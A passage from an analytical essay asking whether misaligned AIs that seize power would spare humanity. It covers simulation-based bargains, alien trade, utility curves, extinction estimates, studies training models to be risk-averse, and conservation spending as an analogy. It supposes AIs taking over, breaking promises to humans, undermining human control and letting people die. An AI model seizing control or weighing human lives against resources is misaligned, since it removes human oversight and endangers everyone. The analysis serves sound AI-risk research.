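Thompson's model fits best in the period when AIs still depend on mines, chip factories and power stations staffed by humans. Killing everyone then would cut off an AI's supplies. People might use that period to extract a promise of good treatment later. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep such a promise, because nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Thompson's model doesn't require the AI to be honest, but the AI treats people tolerably only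 as long as it benefits from doing so.

### Selling humans to aliens

Even if humans have nothing to offer the AI, someone else might offer it something in exchange for their survival. In the simplest version, the AI spreads through space and eventually meets an alien civilization. Some of the aliens would like humans to exist, and they offer the AI energy or territory in return. If the AI foresees this trade, it has a reason to preserve humans.

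When asked why aliens would care about humans if the AI doesn't, one commenter answered that there may be many kinds of aliens, and only some of them have to care. Greenblatt similarly argues in his notes for Redwood Research that a tiny fraction of powerful beings could be enough, if they devoted a non-trivial share of their resources to preserving humans. His 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive includes cases where the motive is compensation from others.

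A reader of those notes put the total at no more than 10–15%, with 5–10% for everything involving aliens. The reader thought that kind aliens would also have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. Neither estimate is based on observations of aliens, so the gap between them mostly reflects different guesses about what aliens would want.

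Even if some aliens would pay an AI for preserved humans, that might not save anyone's life on Earth. David Matolcsi, who has defended the idea of outside payments in detail, estimates that expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away. An AI hoping to sell to them could keep people alive until the two met, or it could store their brain scans in a lump of diamond. If the buyers would accept scans, the AI would have little reason to look after the people.

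### Paying for mercy in a simulation

Matolcsi's own proposal would give the AI a reason to spare living people straight away. He traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted to an online discussion group in 2007, and Christiano sketched a version of it in his comment under Soares's essay. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, spells out how it might work:

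1. In some world, humans succeed at alignment and come to control a large part of the universe.
2. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build a superintelligence. The simulations are good enough to fool a young AI that has only just taken over.
3. If an AI takes over inside a simulation, the humans outside watch what it does.
4. If it spares its humans and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, it receives ten planets in the real universe. It has to make the change before it becomes clever enough to test whether its world is real.
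5. If it harms them or stops to run tests first, the best it can expect is a computer to live on.

Now suppose that an AI really does take over Earth. It has no way of knowing whether its world is one of the simulations. If it is, sparing people earns ten planets. If it isn't, sparing people costs one. For an AI that simply wants as many planets as possible, and gives the simulation a probability of *p*, mercy is worthwhile when

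10*p* > 1 − *p*,

or when *p* is more than one in eleven, about 9%. It doesn't have to care about people at all. By the time it has learned that its world is real, it has already made itself harmless to them.

If expanding later also puts galaxies out of the AI's reach, it loses more than one planet by sparing humanity. Matolcsi accepts this and would raise the reward to match. He puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million for each year of delay, even if aliens are racing to claim the same territory, and thinks enough people would want to compensate the AI for it. An AI that only wanted to survive would be easier to persuade, since it would care much more about the risk of being switched off than about an extra planet.

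### Bargains between worlds

A similar bargain might work without simulations, through acausal trade. Imagine humans run one world and a paperclip-making AI runs another, with no contact between them. The humans would turn ten planets into paperclips if they predicted that the AI would spare the humans in its world in return. The AI would spare them if it predicted that people elsewhere reward such behaviour. If both predict correctly, the AI ends up with more paperclips across all worlds, and the humans save people they will never meet.

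For this to work, the AI has to value paperclips it will never see and base its decisions on what distant minds would predict. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* warns against assuming that an AI will make decisions this way. Even if such reasoning is the best way to get what you want by some standards, agents who use it may not acquire more resources or outcompete the rest. Training might just as easily produce an AI that ignores worlds it can't causally affect.

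Matolcsi thinks his simulations and acausal trade are basically the same deal. He would still run the simulations, because an AI uninterested in acausal reasoning might worry that it was in a simulation.

### Soares's objections

Soares had argued against such hopes before Matolcsi wrote. He said that an AI cooperates when it expects to get more of what it wants, never out of fellow feeling for others who reason as it does. In his view, if people build and release an AI without being able to tell whether it will reciprocate, it gains nothing by reciprocating. He also argued that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence with a simulation, that nobody could get half the universe by offering less than half in return, and that a sensible AI would ignore threats.

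Matolcsi agrees with much of this but thinks his plan avoids the problems. A civilization that spans galaxies would build the simulations. He asks the AI for one planet and offers it ten in return, and he wants every simulated AI to be glad it existed, even if it refuses the deal. Soares also doubted that simulators would reward mercy in particular, since they might just as well reward an AI for making corkscrews. Matolcsi replied that humanity's descendants are among the beings most likely to simulate Earth at this point in its history.

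They argued longest about whether there would be enough survivors to compensate the AI for sparing humans. The survivors might live in other branches of reality, since the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. Soares supposed that humanity's survival would have taken 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. Humanity would then survive in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave away all they had, they would struggle to secure a single star for the branches that failed.

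This can be true even if you think humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. You may give a coin that has already landed under someone's hand a 50% chance of being heads, but it won't be heads in half of the branches that split off from now on. Soares suspects that humanity's fate is like that coin.

Matolcsi thinks the world is more chaotic. He argued that quantum accidents affect who is born and who falls ill, so if one person's work on AI safety makes any noticeable difference to the outcome, the chance that a few accidents could change it must be far higher than 1 in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, but guessed that they wouldn't be enough for a doomed Earth today.

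Survivors whose history split from ours last year would remember us and want to help, but almost none of them exist if we are doomed. There might be far more survivors whose history split off centuries ago, but they would have countless other lost civilizations to rescue and no special reason to choose ours.

Humans who survive might also decide not to hand over the reward. Matolcsi wants to commit himself now, because he fears that a million years after surviving he won't feel like spending ten planets on strangers. One commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. Another commenter observed that an AI that had won could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it was safe to be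 ruthless. Matolcsi thinks the simulations would take relatively few resources, but the AI would also have to offer larger rewards than humans would, and some humans would give up far more than a planet to save Earth.

Matolcsi proposed a bet, and while they worked out its terms, he changed Soares's mind on part of the argument. Soares had claimed that simulators would waste effort on civilizations that never existed, but he conceded that they could avoid this by waiting for real civilizations in their region to reach the point of launching a dangerous AI.

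Soares still thinks the whole scheme comes down to selling humans to aliens. Instead of hiding and giving the AI two stars if it gave one to its creators, the simulators could reveal themselves, buy the creators for one star and give them the other. He expects most such buyers to act on their own whims, so they would probably do something strange with the people they bought rather than something nice. Matolcsi replied that simulations could still protect people where an AI had found no friendly aliens within reach.

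Matolcsi doesn't consider any of this a reliable defence. An AI might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. It might also scan everyone's brain and destroy their bodies because that takes fewer resources, and he would still reward it with two planets. He would reduce the reward for every person killed during a takeover, but he admits that this wouldn't deter an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances of winning the universe.

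## Does caring a little lead to paying a little?

An AI that cares a little about humans will sometimes give up a little to preserve them, but not by default. It may prefer that humans exist and still refuse to give up a billionth of its resources for them, because a billionth of everything it could reach is an enormous amount. Its choice depends on how much it still wants more once it has nearly everything.

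### The price of the last billionth

Suppose an AI has taken over and, for whatever reason, cares a little about human survival. Let *v*(*r*) be the value it gets from a share *r* of all the resources it could reach, so that *v*(1) is the value of having everything. Preserving humanity costs a share *c*, mostly through delay, and human survival is worth *w* to the AI. It ends up with *v*(1) if it lets humanity die and *v*(1 − *c*) + *w* if it doesn't, so it preserves humanity when

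*w* > *v*(1) − *v*(1 − *c*).

The right-hand side is what the last sliver of resources is worth to the AI, and that depends on the shape of *v*.

In the linear case, every galaxy is worth the same, so *v*(*r*) = *Vr* and the condition is again *w* > *cV*. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. A billionth of them is about four galaxies, or 50 stars for every living person if each galaxy has 100 billion stars. To preserve humanity, a linear AI has to value it more than the best thing it could do with all of those stars.

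An AI that cares a little about people might still refuse to give up even a billionth of its resources to save them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. For this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. The reader thought it would slow its industry down to keep people alive. It would certainly give up the Sun for them, but a billionth of its resources is 400 billion stars, 50,000 times as many as it would give up. It would also accept a delay of just under an hour at most, because in that time eight million stars slip out of reach.

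Other AIs might care less and less about each extra galaxy. With logarithmic values, every doubling of resources is worth the same, so *v*(*r*) = *A* ln *r* plus a constant, and giving up a tiny share *c* lowers *v* by almost exactly *Ac*. With saturating values, *v* levels off at a ceiling *B*, as in *v*(*r*) = *B*(1 − e^(−*ar*)), where a larger *a* means the AI is satisfied sooner. Giving up the same share then lowers *v* by only about *Bac*e^(−*a*).

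Here is how much human survival must be worth to each AI when *c* is a billionth, as a fraction of the value it gets from all its resources.

| How the AI values resources | Smallest *w* that saves humanity |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Logarithmic, counting from its first star | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Saturating, half satisfied with 7% of resources | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Saturating, half satisfied with 1.4% of resources | 1 × 10⁻²⁹ |

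An AI that was half satisfied with a single galaxy would preserve humanity for practically any concern above zero.

### Absolute and relative concern

The logarithmic AI looks only moderately better than the linear one in the table, but the gap widens as the AIs gain resources. Suppose each holds one galaxy and would give up at most a billionth of it, or 100 stars, to save humanity. Both then expand to four billion galaxies. The linear AI will still give up only 100 stars, because each star is worth as much to it as before. The logarithmic AI will give up a billionth of its new holdings, or four galaxies.

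The linear AI has absolute concern, meaning that it will give up at most a fixed amount of resources to preserve humanity, however much it has. The logarithmic AI has relative concern, meaning that it will give up at most a fixed share of its resources. Defenders of the low-cost argument say that preserving humanity would take only a small share of the AI's resources, so they need an AI with relative concern, or one with enough absolute concern to give up several galaxies.

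Ord writes that relative scale is what matters for most purposes, even though delay loses thousands of stars every second. He reasons that waiting can improve what a civilisation achieves in every galaxy it reaches. The benefit of saving eight billion people on one planet doesn't grow with the number of galaxies in this way, so a linear AI could agree with Ord about patience and still refuse to wait for humanity.

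### When a satisfied AI is still dangerous

A saturating AI loses very little value by giving up a few galaxies, but a great deal by losing everything. If letting people live adds a probability *q* that they somehow bring it down, *w* has to exceed about *qB* as well as the value of the resources it gives up. With *q* at one in a billion, the threshold in the last row of the table rises from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁻⁹. People's safety then depends on how harmless they are to the AI, and hardly at all on the resources they use.

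It also has a reason to take over in the first place. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give AIs the small things they want, such as a high score from a grader, as long as the AIs aren't caught undermining human control. An AI that wanted nothing else would rebel only if it were more confident of winning than of the developers keeping their word. That may hold for a while, but the essay concedes that once such AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity, they are still at high risk of taking control.

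### Which curve do current models have?

Economists estimate the shape of *v* from how people choose between gambles. Someone with linear values is risk neutral and takes whichever bet has the higher average payoff. Someone with logarithmic or saturating values will accept a lower average payoff in return for certainty.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens and a sure payment of between 5 and 15. The coin flip yields 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 treated it as equal to a sure 7.57, which is risk averse. GPT-5.6 treated it as equal to 9.49, which the paper counts as perfectly risk neutral. In many cases the newer models seemed to value a good in proportion to its amount. GPT-5.6 Sol was also surprisingly insensitive to what the payoffs were and to legal or moral constraints. Claude Opus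 5 was the exception among the leading models, being more risk averse and more sensitive to context.

This result counts slightly against the low-cost argument, but it is weak evidence about how a model would value galaxies. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a model's utility could rise linearly over 20 tokens and level off long before the model had a planet. Mikaelson and colleagues also didn't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values having more of the good, and they warn that choices in lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

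Developers could instead try to choose the curve. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models towards the saturating function *u*(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*), where *x* is in dollars (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*). An agent with these values likes a coin flip for $100 about as much as a sure $38. All the money beyond its first $1,000 combined adds less than a twenty-thousandth of the value of that first $1,000. The aim is to make misaligned AIs easy to buy off before they rebel, but an AI that kept such values after a takeover would also need very little concern for humanity to spare it.

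The researchers wrote a description of a risk-averse character and gave it to one copy of each model. They then trained a second copy, which never saw the description, to respond like the first. The second copies of two Gemma models nearly matched the first copies, but those of two Qwen models did less well. When the test format changed, the best second copies of the Qwen models still chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for Qwen models trained directly on the original format. For Gemma, direct training worked as well or better.

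In the Gemma models, the training carried over strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about lives saved. The weaker transfer may be better for humanity, since an AI whose concern for lives also saturated might be content to preserve a few thousand people. The training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. An impatient AI loses more from delay, so training that flattens *v* could also raise *c*.

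### Apples and peaches

A commenter objected to Greenblatt that an AI could like humans mildly and still want a galaxy more. By analogy, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy peaches every time, unless they get bored of them, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. The commenter concluded that small motives have no effect by default, and that they count only if the AI's mind has some extra feature that makes them count.

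Greenblatt replied that his definition of slight caring already includes giving up the resources needed to preserve humanity, so he wasn't relying on boredom or diminishing returns. He would call the taste for apples a slight preference. He thinks the stronger kind of concern is fairly natural, because people have it. He argues that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or kill aliens for their possessions when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little.

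He's right that people often refuse to trade lives for gain, however large the gain. But refusing to kill people is different from giving up resources to rescue them. Most of the deaths he expects from industrial expansion would be side effects, and people are much less scrupulous about side effects than about murder. An AI with the same scruples might make the planet unlivable without ever attacking anyone.

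Greenblatt and the commenter agreed about more than it first seemed. The commenter accepted that relative concern describes some human behaviour, but thought it did not fit a generic AI trained by reinforcement learning well, since in that kind of training a system learns whatever earns it reward. Greenblatt accepted that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would kill everyone. Such an AI has no reason to favour humans just because they were using the matter first.

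The commenter also doubted that a weak preference would survive a long project. An AI might say it would preserve Earth when asked a quick question, but preserving Earth takes many decisions, and at each one the AI could choose something it likes more. If it chose Earth 90% of the time at each of 100 independent steps, it would choose Earth at every step about once in 38,000 attempts. This calculation assumes the AI never commits itself to a plan, and a superintelligence probably could. Still, the argument is a good reason not to read much into a model's answers about what it would do for humanity.

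### A mind with many motives

Relative concern makes more sense if you think of a mind as a set of competing motives, each controlling a share of its resources. Christiano has suggested measuring an AI's kindness by the fraction of these motives that are kind. The more separate motives an AI has, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them involve caring about weak creatures.

If kindness governs the use of a billionth of the AI's resources, that share is four galaxies. A month's delay loses about 0.07 of a galaxy, so the share could replace what the AI's other motives lose from the wait, with plenty left over. This works even if humans are worth less than a galaxy by the standard of those other motives.

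Caring a little about humanity would lead an AI to use a few of its resources to preserve it only if those resources are divided among its motives. If all the motives are instead weighed together in each decision, one with a billionth of the total weight is overridden every time. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave even odds that an AI able to reflect on its own goals would end up in effect maximising its strongest motivation, because one motive might come to determine every decision. Dividing the resources would also give every other motive a share, including any that favours using Earth for a data centre and has a large enough share to override kindness.

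Soares has a different worry. Something even better might lie right next to the thing you care about, and then you would spend the resources on that. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into wiser creatures that understand friendship. Suppose the AI can use the resources that would preserve humanity to make something it prefers, worth *w*′. Its choice is between

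*v*(1 − *c*) + *w* and *v*(1 − *c*) + *w*′.

Preserving humanity and creating the substitute take the same amount of resources, so that amount doesn't affect which one the AI chooses. If *w*′ is greater than *w*, it chooses the substitute, even if preserving humanity would take only a trillionth of its resources. It could do both if it valued humans for their own sake and had resources to spare. But if it only wants something human-like to exist, the substitute satisfies that wish and leaves it no reason to protect the original humans.

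### Greenblatt's estimates step by step

In September 2025 Greenblatt put numbers on his views in notes for Redwood Research. Every input is a judgement, and he calls the notes "pretty low-effort". But he shows most of his steps, so we can check whether the answers follow from the inputs. All the figures assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over.

| Step | His figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
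| The AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive | 85% | Judgement |
| A small motive fails to suffice | 20% | Judgement |
| The motive exists and suffices | About 70% | 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% |
| Failure rate after allowing for large motives | 15% | 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% |
| Industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people | 25% | 1 − 0.85 × 0.85 = 28% |
| Industrial expansion causes extinction | 15% | Judgement |
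| An AI that wants people dead causes extinction | 4% | Judgement |
| The takeover itself causes extinction | 5% | Judgement |
| Extinction from any cause | About 25% | 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 22% |
| Expected share of people who die | About 50% | 22% + 78% × 36% = 50% |

The 20% covers AIs that are impatient, are in an industrial race, or never act on a tiny priority. Greenblatt lowers it because he sees a 30% chance that the AI's motive is large enough for it to spend more than a thousandth of its resources, and a motive that large would probably overcome those obstacles. He then lowers the 28% slightly because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

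He expects industrial expansion to kill about 30% of people on average. Of those 30 percentage points, 15 come from extinction, 7 from worlds where a high fraction die but some survive, and about 7 from worlds where fewer die. He adds an 8% chance that AIs kill many people because they actively want to, which includes the 4% chance of extinction. He expects the takeover itself to kill 25% of people on average if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Treating these risks as independent gives about 36% deaths in worlds where humanity survives, close to his own figure of 35%.

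So the arithmetic holds up, apart from some generous rounding. His definitions matter too. He defines extinction as a takeover that leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI uploads them against their will and they wouldn't accept it on reflection, or rewires them into someone extremely different. He doesn't count an upload that people agree to as a death.

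The answer depends mostly on the first row. Greenblatt's 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion equals the chance he gives to an AI having no motive at all to preserve humanity, which fits his view that such an AI would let everyone die. If we keep that link and his other numbers, we can replace his 85% chance that the AI cares at least a little with other people's guesses. The reader who put that chance at 10–15% would get extinction in 86–91% of takeovers.

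Greenblatt's argument relies heavily on trade with aliens or distant civilisations. In the comments he put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind for its own reasons at roughly 50%. He later said the chance was above 50% but that trade mattered more. Someone who accepts the 50% figure and expects nothing from trade would estimate that about 54% of takeovers end in extinction, more than double his estimate.

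His own estimates have also changed. In an earlier comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and two-to-one odds that they would then kill everyone. When a reader asked why the estimate was so high, he said he felt "more like 1⁄3 ish today", and he later edited the comment to say perhaps 20%. His 2025 estimate of 25% for complete extinction is higher than that 20%, even though the 20% included cases with some survivors. These are informal guesses, so a difference of ten points between two of them means very little.

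### Christiano's and Levin's figures

Christiano once put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. These figures imply a 50% chance that most humans die if an AI takes over, which is consistent with his reply to Soares. Greenblatt's 50% is instead the average share of people who die, though Christiano thinks the two are fairly close. Christiano also asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

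John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expected about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. He thought that people facing boiling oceans would fight, and that an AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He also argued that societies hold up under attack until their armies, hospitals and power grids fail, after which deaths soar. He therefore considered a death toll of about half of humanity unlikely, just as few air accidents kill about half of those on board.

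That argument is about how deaths cluster, and it doesn't by itself raise the average. An even chance of everyone dying or no one dying also averages 50%. Levin's higher figure seems to come from what he counts as a takeover. Before assuming one, he gives a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny remnant in a zoo, 8% to AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. You get 89% if you treat the first two groups as takeovers, leave out the third, and assume that half of humanity dies in the middle group:

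(29 + 4) / 37 = 89%.

On that reading, a takeover doesn't count as one if nearly everyone survives. Greenblatt's definition includes such takeovers, which lowers his average. If a tenth of Levin's 63% were bloodless takeovers, his figure would fall to about 76%, even though he would think AI just as dangerous.

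## Did powerful societies save species when saving them was cheap?

Powerful societies saved some species but let others die out that they could have saved for very little money. Reducing the risk to every known threatened species would cost roughly a ten-thousandth of world output, and governments and charities pay for only a small part of that. Australia, one of the world's richest countries, has lost at least two species this century that it could probably have saved for less than a millionth of its annual income.

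### The price of saving every threatened species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which grades species by their risk of extinction. Species graded Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered count as threatened. In *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets*, McCarthy and colleagues (2012) estimated the annual cost, over ten years, of moving every threatened species at least one grade towards safety.

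McCarthy and colleagues started with birds, the best-known group. Experts on 211 threatened bird species told them how much people had recently spent on each species and how much it needed. They then estimated the needs of the rest from each species' range size, its dependence on forest and the economies of the countries it lives in. The total for 1,115 species was $1.23 billion a year if each species were saved separately, or $875 million if costs were shared among species living in the same places.

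The estimate for other species uses records from New Zealand, where conserving a threatened bird costs 4.2 times the median for other species. Birds made up 7.65% of threatened species, which implies a total of about 14,600. At $1.1 million a year for the average bird and about $260,000 for each of the other 13,500 species, the total is nearly $4.8 billion a year. Sharing costs would reduce it to $3.4 billion.

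World output in 2012 was about $75 trillion. Here is how the needs compare with what people were spending.

| Purpose | Cost per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to reduce the risk to all threatened species | $3.4–4.8 billion | 45–63 millionths |
| Needed to protect and manage all important sites on land | $76 billion | About a thousandth |
| Spent on threatened birds | $110–150 million | 1.4–2 millionths |
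| Spent on managing bird sites that already had protection | $3.3 billion | 44 millionths |

The second row is so much larger because it includes land. More than three quarters of the cost of protecting the sites that matter to birds would go on buying land or compensating people who could otherwise have farmed it. McCarthy and colleagues point out that saving both the species and the sites would still cost less than a fifth of what the world's consumers spend on soft drinks.

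The last row shows that people already spent far more than a millionth of their income on nature. They still left most threatened species without what they needed.

The Red List has grown a great deal since then, largely because biologists have assessed more species. It covered 175,909 species in July 2026, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026). By December it listed 50,633 as threatened, up from 40,084 in 2021, according to a Serbian news report, *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026). If the added species cost as much as the non-birds in the 2012 estimate, the bill would now be about $20 billion a year in today's money, or less than 0.02% of world output. This crude extrapolation leaves out every species that nobody has assessed. Moving a species down one grade also doesn't make it permanently safe,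 and many would need money for more than ten years.

### One bird and a billionth

An AI that spared humanity would be saving one species, so the cost of saving a single species is a better comparison than the total. A billionth of world output in 2012 was $75,000. The typical threatened bird species needed $848,000 a year, or about 11 billionths of world output, and received $65,000, or just under one billionth.

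People already give a typical threatened bird species about the share of their resources that Greenblatt and Christiano hope an AI would give humanity, but the species needs several times more. Rescue can take less, since 25 threatened species that moved to a safer grade between 1988 and 2008 had a median cost of $219,000 a year, or three billionths of humanity's resources. Only seven of the 211 species in the sample were getting more than 90% of the funding experts thought they needed.

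This slightly supports the low-cost argument, since it shows that a civilisation with many other interests can spend a billionth of its income on a creature most of its members have never heard of. The support is limited because birds are unusually popular, and people don't treat other threatened species as well.

Species do not attract funding by being cheap to save. McCarthy and colleagues found that the most endangered birds cost the least to help, because they usually live in the smallest areas. If people were trying to save as many species as they could afford, they would fund those birds first.

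### Who gets the money

*Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) covers about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years. Only about 6% of threatened species received any of the funding, while 29% of it went to species that the Red List classifies as "Least Concern".

Vertebrates received 83% of the conservation funding, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025). Plants and invertebrates got 6.6% each, and fungi and algae got less than 0.2%. Funding was also uneven among vertebrates. The University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025) reports that 87% of reptile funding went to the seven marine turtle species, although more than a thousand lizard and snake species are threatened. Amphibians, one of the most threatened groups,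 received little, and their share was falling.

The projects add up to $1.93 billion, or about $77 million a year. People must have spent more than that, since the 2012 estimate implies that threatened birds alone were receiving at least $106 million a year. A species without its own project may also benefit from a park set up for something else. Only about 20% of the cost of saving birds is for measures that help a single species, such as captive breeding, and most of the rest would probably help other species nearby too.

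*Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* used a broader measure, comparing the threats each species faces with the action recorded in major databases. It found that action was notably insufficient or absent for 58% of threatened land species. Some of those species may be getting help that the databases don't record. Even so, the gap between 58% and 94% suggests that many species are protected only because they live near something people like or in a place people wanted to keep.

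The same bias appears in the United States, where the law is supposed to protect endangered species whether or not people find them attractive. In the 1990s, the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman found that ten species received more than half of the money that federal and state agencies could attribute to particular species. Spending tended to be higher for larger animals and lower for species in greater danger, even though agencies had a formal system for ranking species by need. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* describes more recent work by Bellon, which found that a species' popularity on the internet influenced federal funding more than its official priority did.

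A shortage of money can't fully explain this pattern, because agencies with a fixed budget could still have spent it on the species in most danger. People care about other species, but about some far more than others. If an AI's concern for living things were similarly uneven, we could infer little about humanity's prospects from its total spending on them. We would need to know whether humans were among the species it favored.

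### Are extinctions slowing down?

Surprisingly few species on the Red List have gone extinct since 1500. Wiens and Saban (2025) counted 989 in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. They also found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) had disappeared completely, out of the 22,760 with at least one assessed species. The worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

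The same two biologists then studied 912 extinct species and found that extinction rates among plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (a group that includes insects and spiders) peaked about a century ago and have since declined, as Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. Wiens attributes the decline partly to conservation. Another possible reason is that islands had already lost many of the species least able to cope with people and rats.

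Official counts miss many extinctions, however. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, extrapolated from molluscs to estimate that between 150,000 and 260,000 known species may have gone extinct since about 1500. They have also criticised Wiens and Saban for dividing the number of recorded extinctions by all known species, most of which nobody has checked. About 300 of the roughly 6,000 mollusc species that biologists have evaluated, or 5%, are known to be extinct. If the unchecked molluscs have died out at a similar rate, thousands more extinctions have gone unrecorded.

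Recent extinctions can also take years to enter the record, which would make any decline look steeper than it is. Wiens and Saban tested for this by adding 37 possibly extinct genera. The three worst decades stayed the same, but some decades between the 1960s and the 2000s then had fairly high extinction rates too.

Extinctions have probably slowed since 1900 in the groups that people watch closely, but they are still much faster than in the deeper past. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* estimates that mammals are now going extinct about 1,700 times as fast as they were at the start of the Late Pleistocene, roughly 130,000 years ago. At the current rate, it would take 810 years to lose as many mammal species as have disappeared since then.

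Most of these losses are poor evidence about what powerful societies will pay to save. About 70% of recorded extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, according to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, and predators and competitors that people brought with them caused many of those. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* links introduced species to the loss of 82 bird species. A ship's crew that let rats ashore in 1750 didn't know the rats would wipe out a bird species, and couldn't have removed them even if they had known.

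Three recent extinctions in Australia are better evidence, because people there saw the danger coming.

### Three Australian extinctions

Between 2009 and 2014, three Australian species went extinct. They were a bat, a rodent and a lizard, and each lived on a single island. Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues (2017), in *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings*, investigated the extinctions as a coroner would investigate unexplained deaths, and concluded that all three were predictable and probably preventable.

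**The Bramble Cay melomys** was a small rodent that lived on five hectares of sand and vegetation in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. The cay is uninhabited and rises no more than three metres above the sea. Biologists estimated that it had several hundred melomys in the late 1970s and about 90 in 1998. In 2004 they recorded 12. The last reported sighting was in 2009, and a thorough search in 2014 found none. Storm surges, made worse by rising seas, had probably drowned the animals and stripped the plants they depended on.

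Biologists had recognised the danger by 1983, and the Australian government listed the species as endangered in 2000. The obvious measure was to breed some in captivity or move them somewhere higher, but one or two key people in Queensland's environment department may have prevented this. The department disliked captive breeding in general and refused to accept any recovery plan that included it, and the national government gave way. The 2008 plan therefore left out the measure most likely to work, and nobody carried out the rest. Woinarski and colleagues found no record of any action to conserve the species. The only money spent on conserving it throughout its decline was probably for writing the plan.

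Two later failures probably made no difference, because both came years after the last sighting. In 2013 the government rejected an application to fund the first substantial project on the melomys. A Queensland official later said that a captive-breeding programme had taken five months to approve and plan, and that by then it was too late. The chance to save the species was between 1998 and 2009. Woinarski told Australian Geographic, in *Another mammal is gone. When will we learn?*, that a captive population would have been "pretty easy to do".

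**The Christmas Island forest skink** was a brown lizard from an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. It was once abundant, but surveys from 1998 onwards showed it was disappearing. In 2006 the person who knew most about the decline, an employee of the national environment department, tried to nominate it for the official list of threatened species. A superior told him not to submit the nomination.

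When the department tried to catch skinks for breeding in 2009, it found only three, all female. The government listed the species in January 2014, about 15 years after the first evidence of a severe decline, and the last captive skink died that May.

An earlier rescue would probably have worked. Two other lizard species found only on Christmas Island disappeared from the wild at about the same time, and the department's captive-breeding programme has kept both alive. The department started that programme partly because of what had happened to the skink and the bat.

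People followed the decline of the **Christmas Island pipistrelle**, a tiny insect-eating bat, far more closely. The researcher Lindy Lumsden surveyed it in 1994, and later monitoring showed its numbers falling at a very steady rate. The government listed it as endangered in 2001 and critically endangered in 2006. The 2004 recovery plan didn't include captive breeding, on the assumption that other measures would work. In 2008 the government turned down an application to study what was killing the bats.

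Researchers and conservation groups began asking for a captive colony that year and made a formal request in January 2009. The government agreed six months later. By then there was probably one bat left, and nobody could catch it. The last recording of the species dates from 26 August 2009.

This case is less clear than the other two. Introduced predators probably killed off the bats, perhaps a giant centipede and a snake, but researchers never established which. Removing either from the whole island might have been impossible. A captive colony could have avoided that problem if it had started by about 2006, but nobody knows whether these bats would have bred in captivity. Woinarski and colleagues say only that the 2009 request may or may not have come too late.

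### What would the rescues have cost?

The 2012 estimates suggest that saving each of these animals would have cost roughly $260,000 a year, if each cost about as much as a typical threatened species other than a bird. Australia's output in 2009 was about $930 billion, so each rescue would have used about a quarter of a millionth of it. A programme on a remote island might have cost three times the average, which would still have been less than a millionth.

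The country would have given up almost nothing else. No one wanted to farm Bramble Cay. The government already owned nearly all of Christmas Island and had made 63% of it a national park, which covered most of the bat's and the skink's ranges.

Australia was also spending money on conservation there at the time. Much of the effort went into controlling yellow crazy ants, an introduced species that was devastating the island's wildlife, but this probably didn't help the bat or the skink. Some of the money for research on both species came by chance, because the government owed the island compensation for clearing habitat to build a refugee detention centre.

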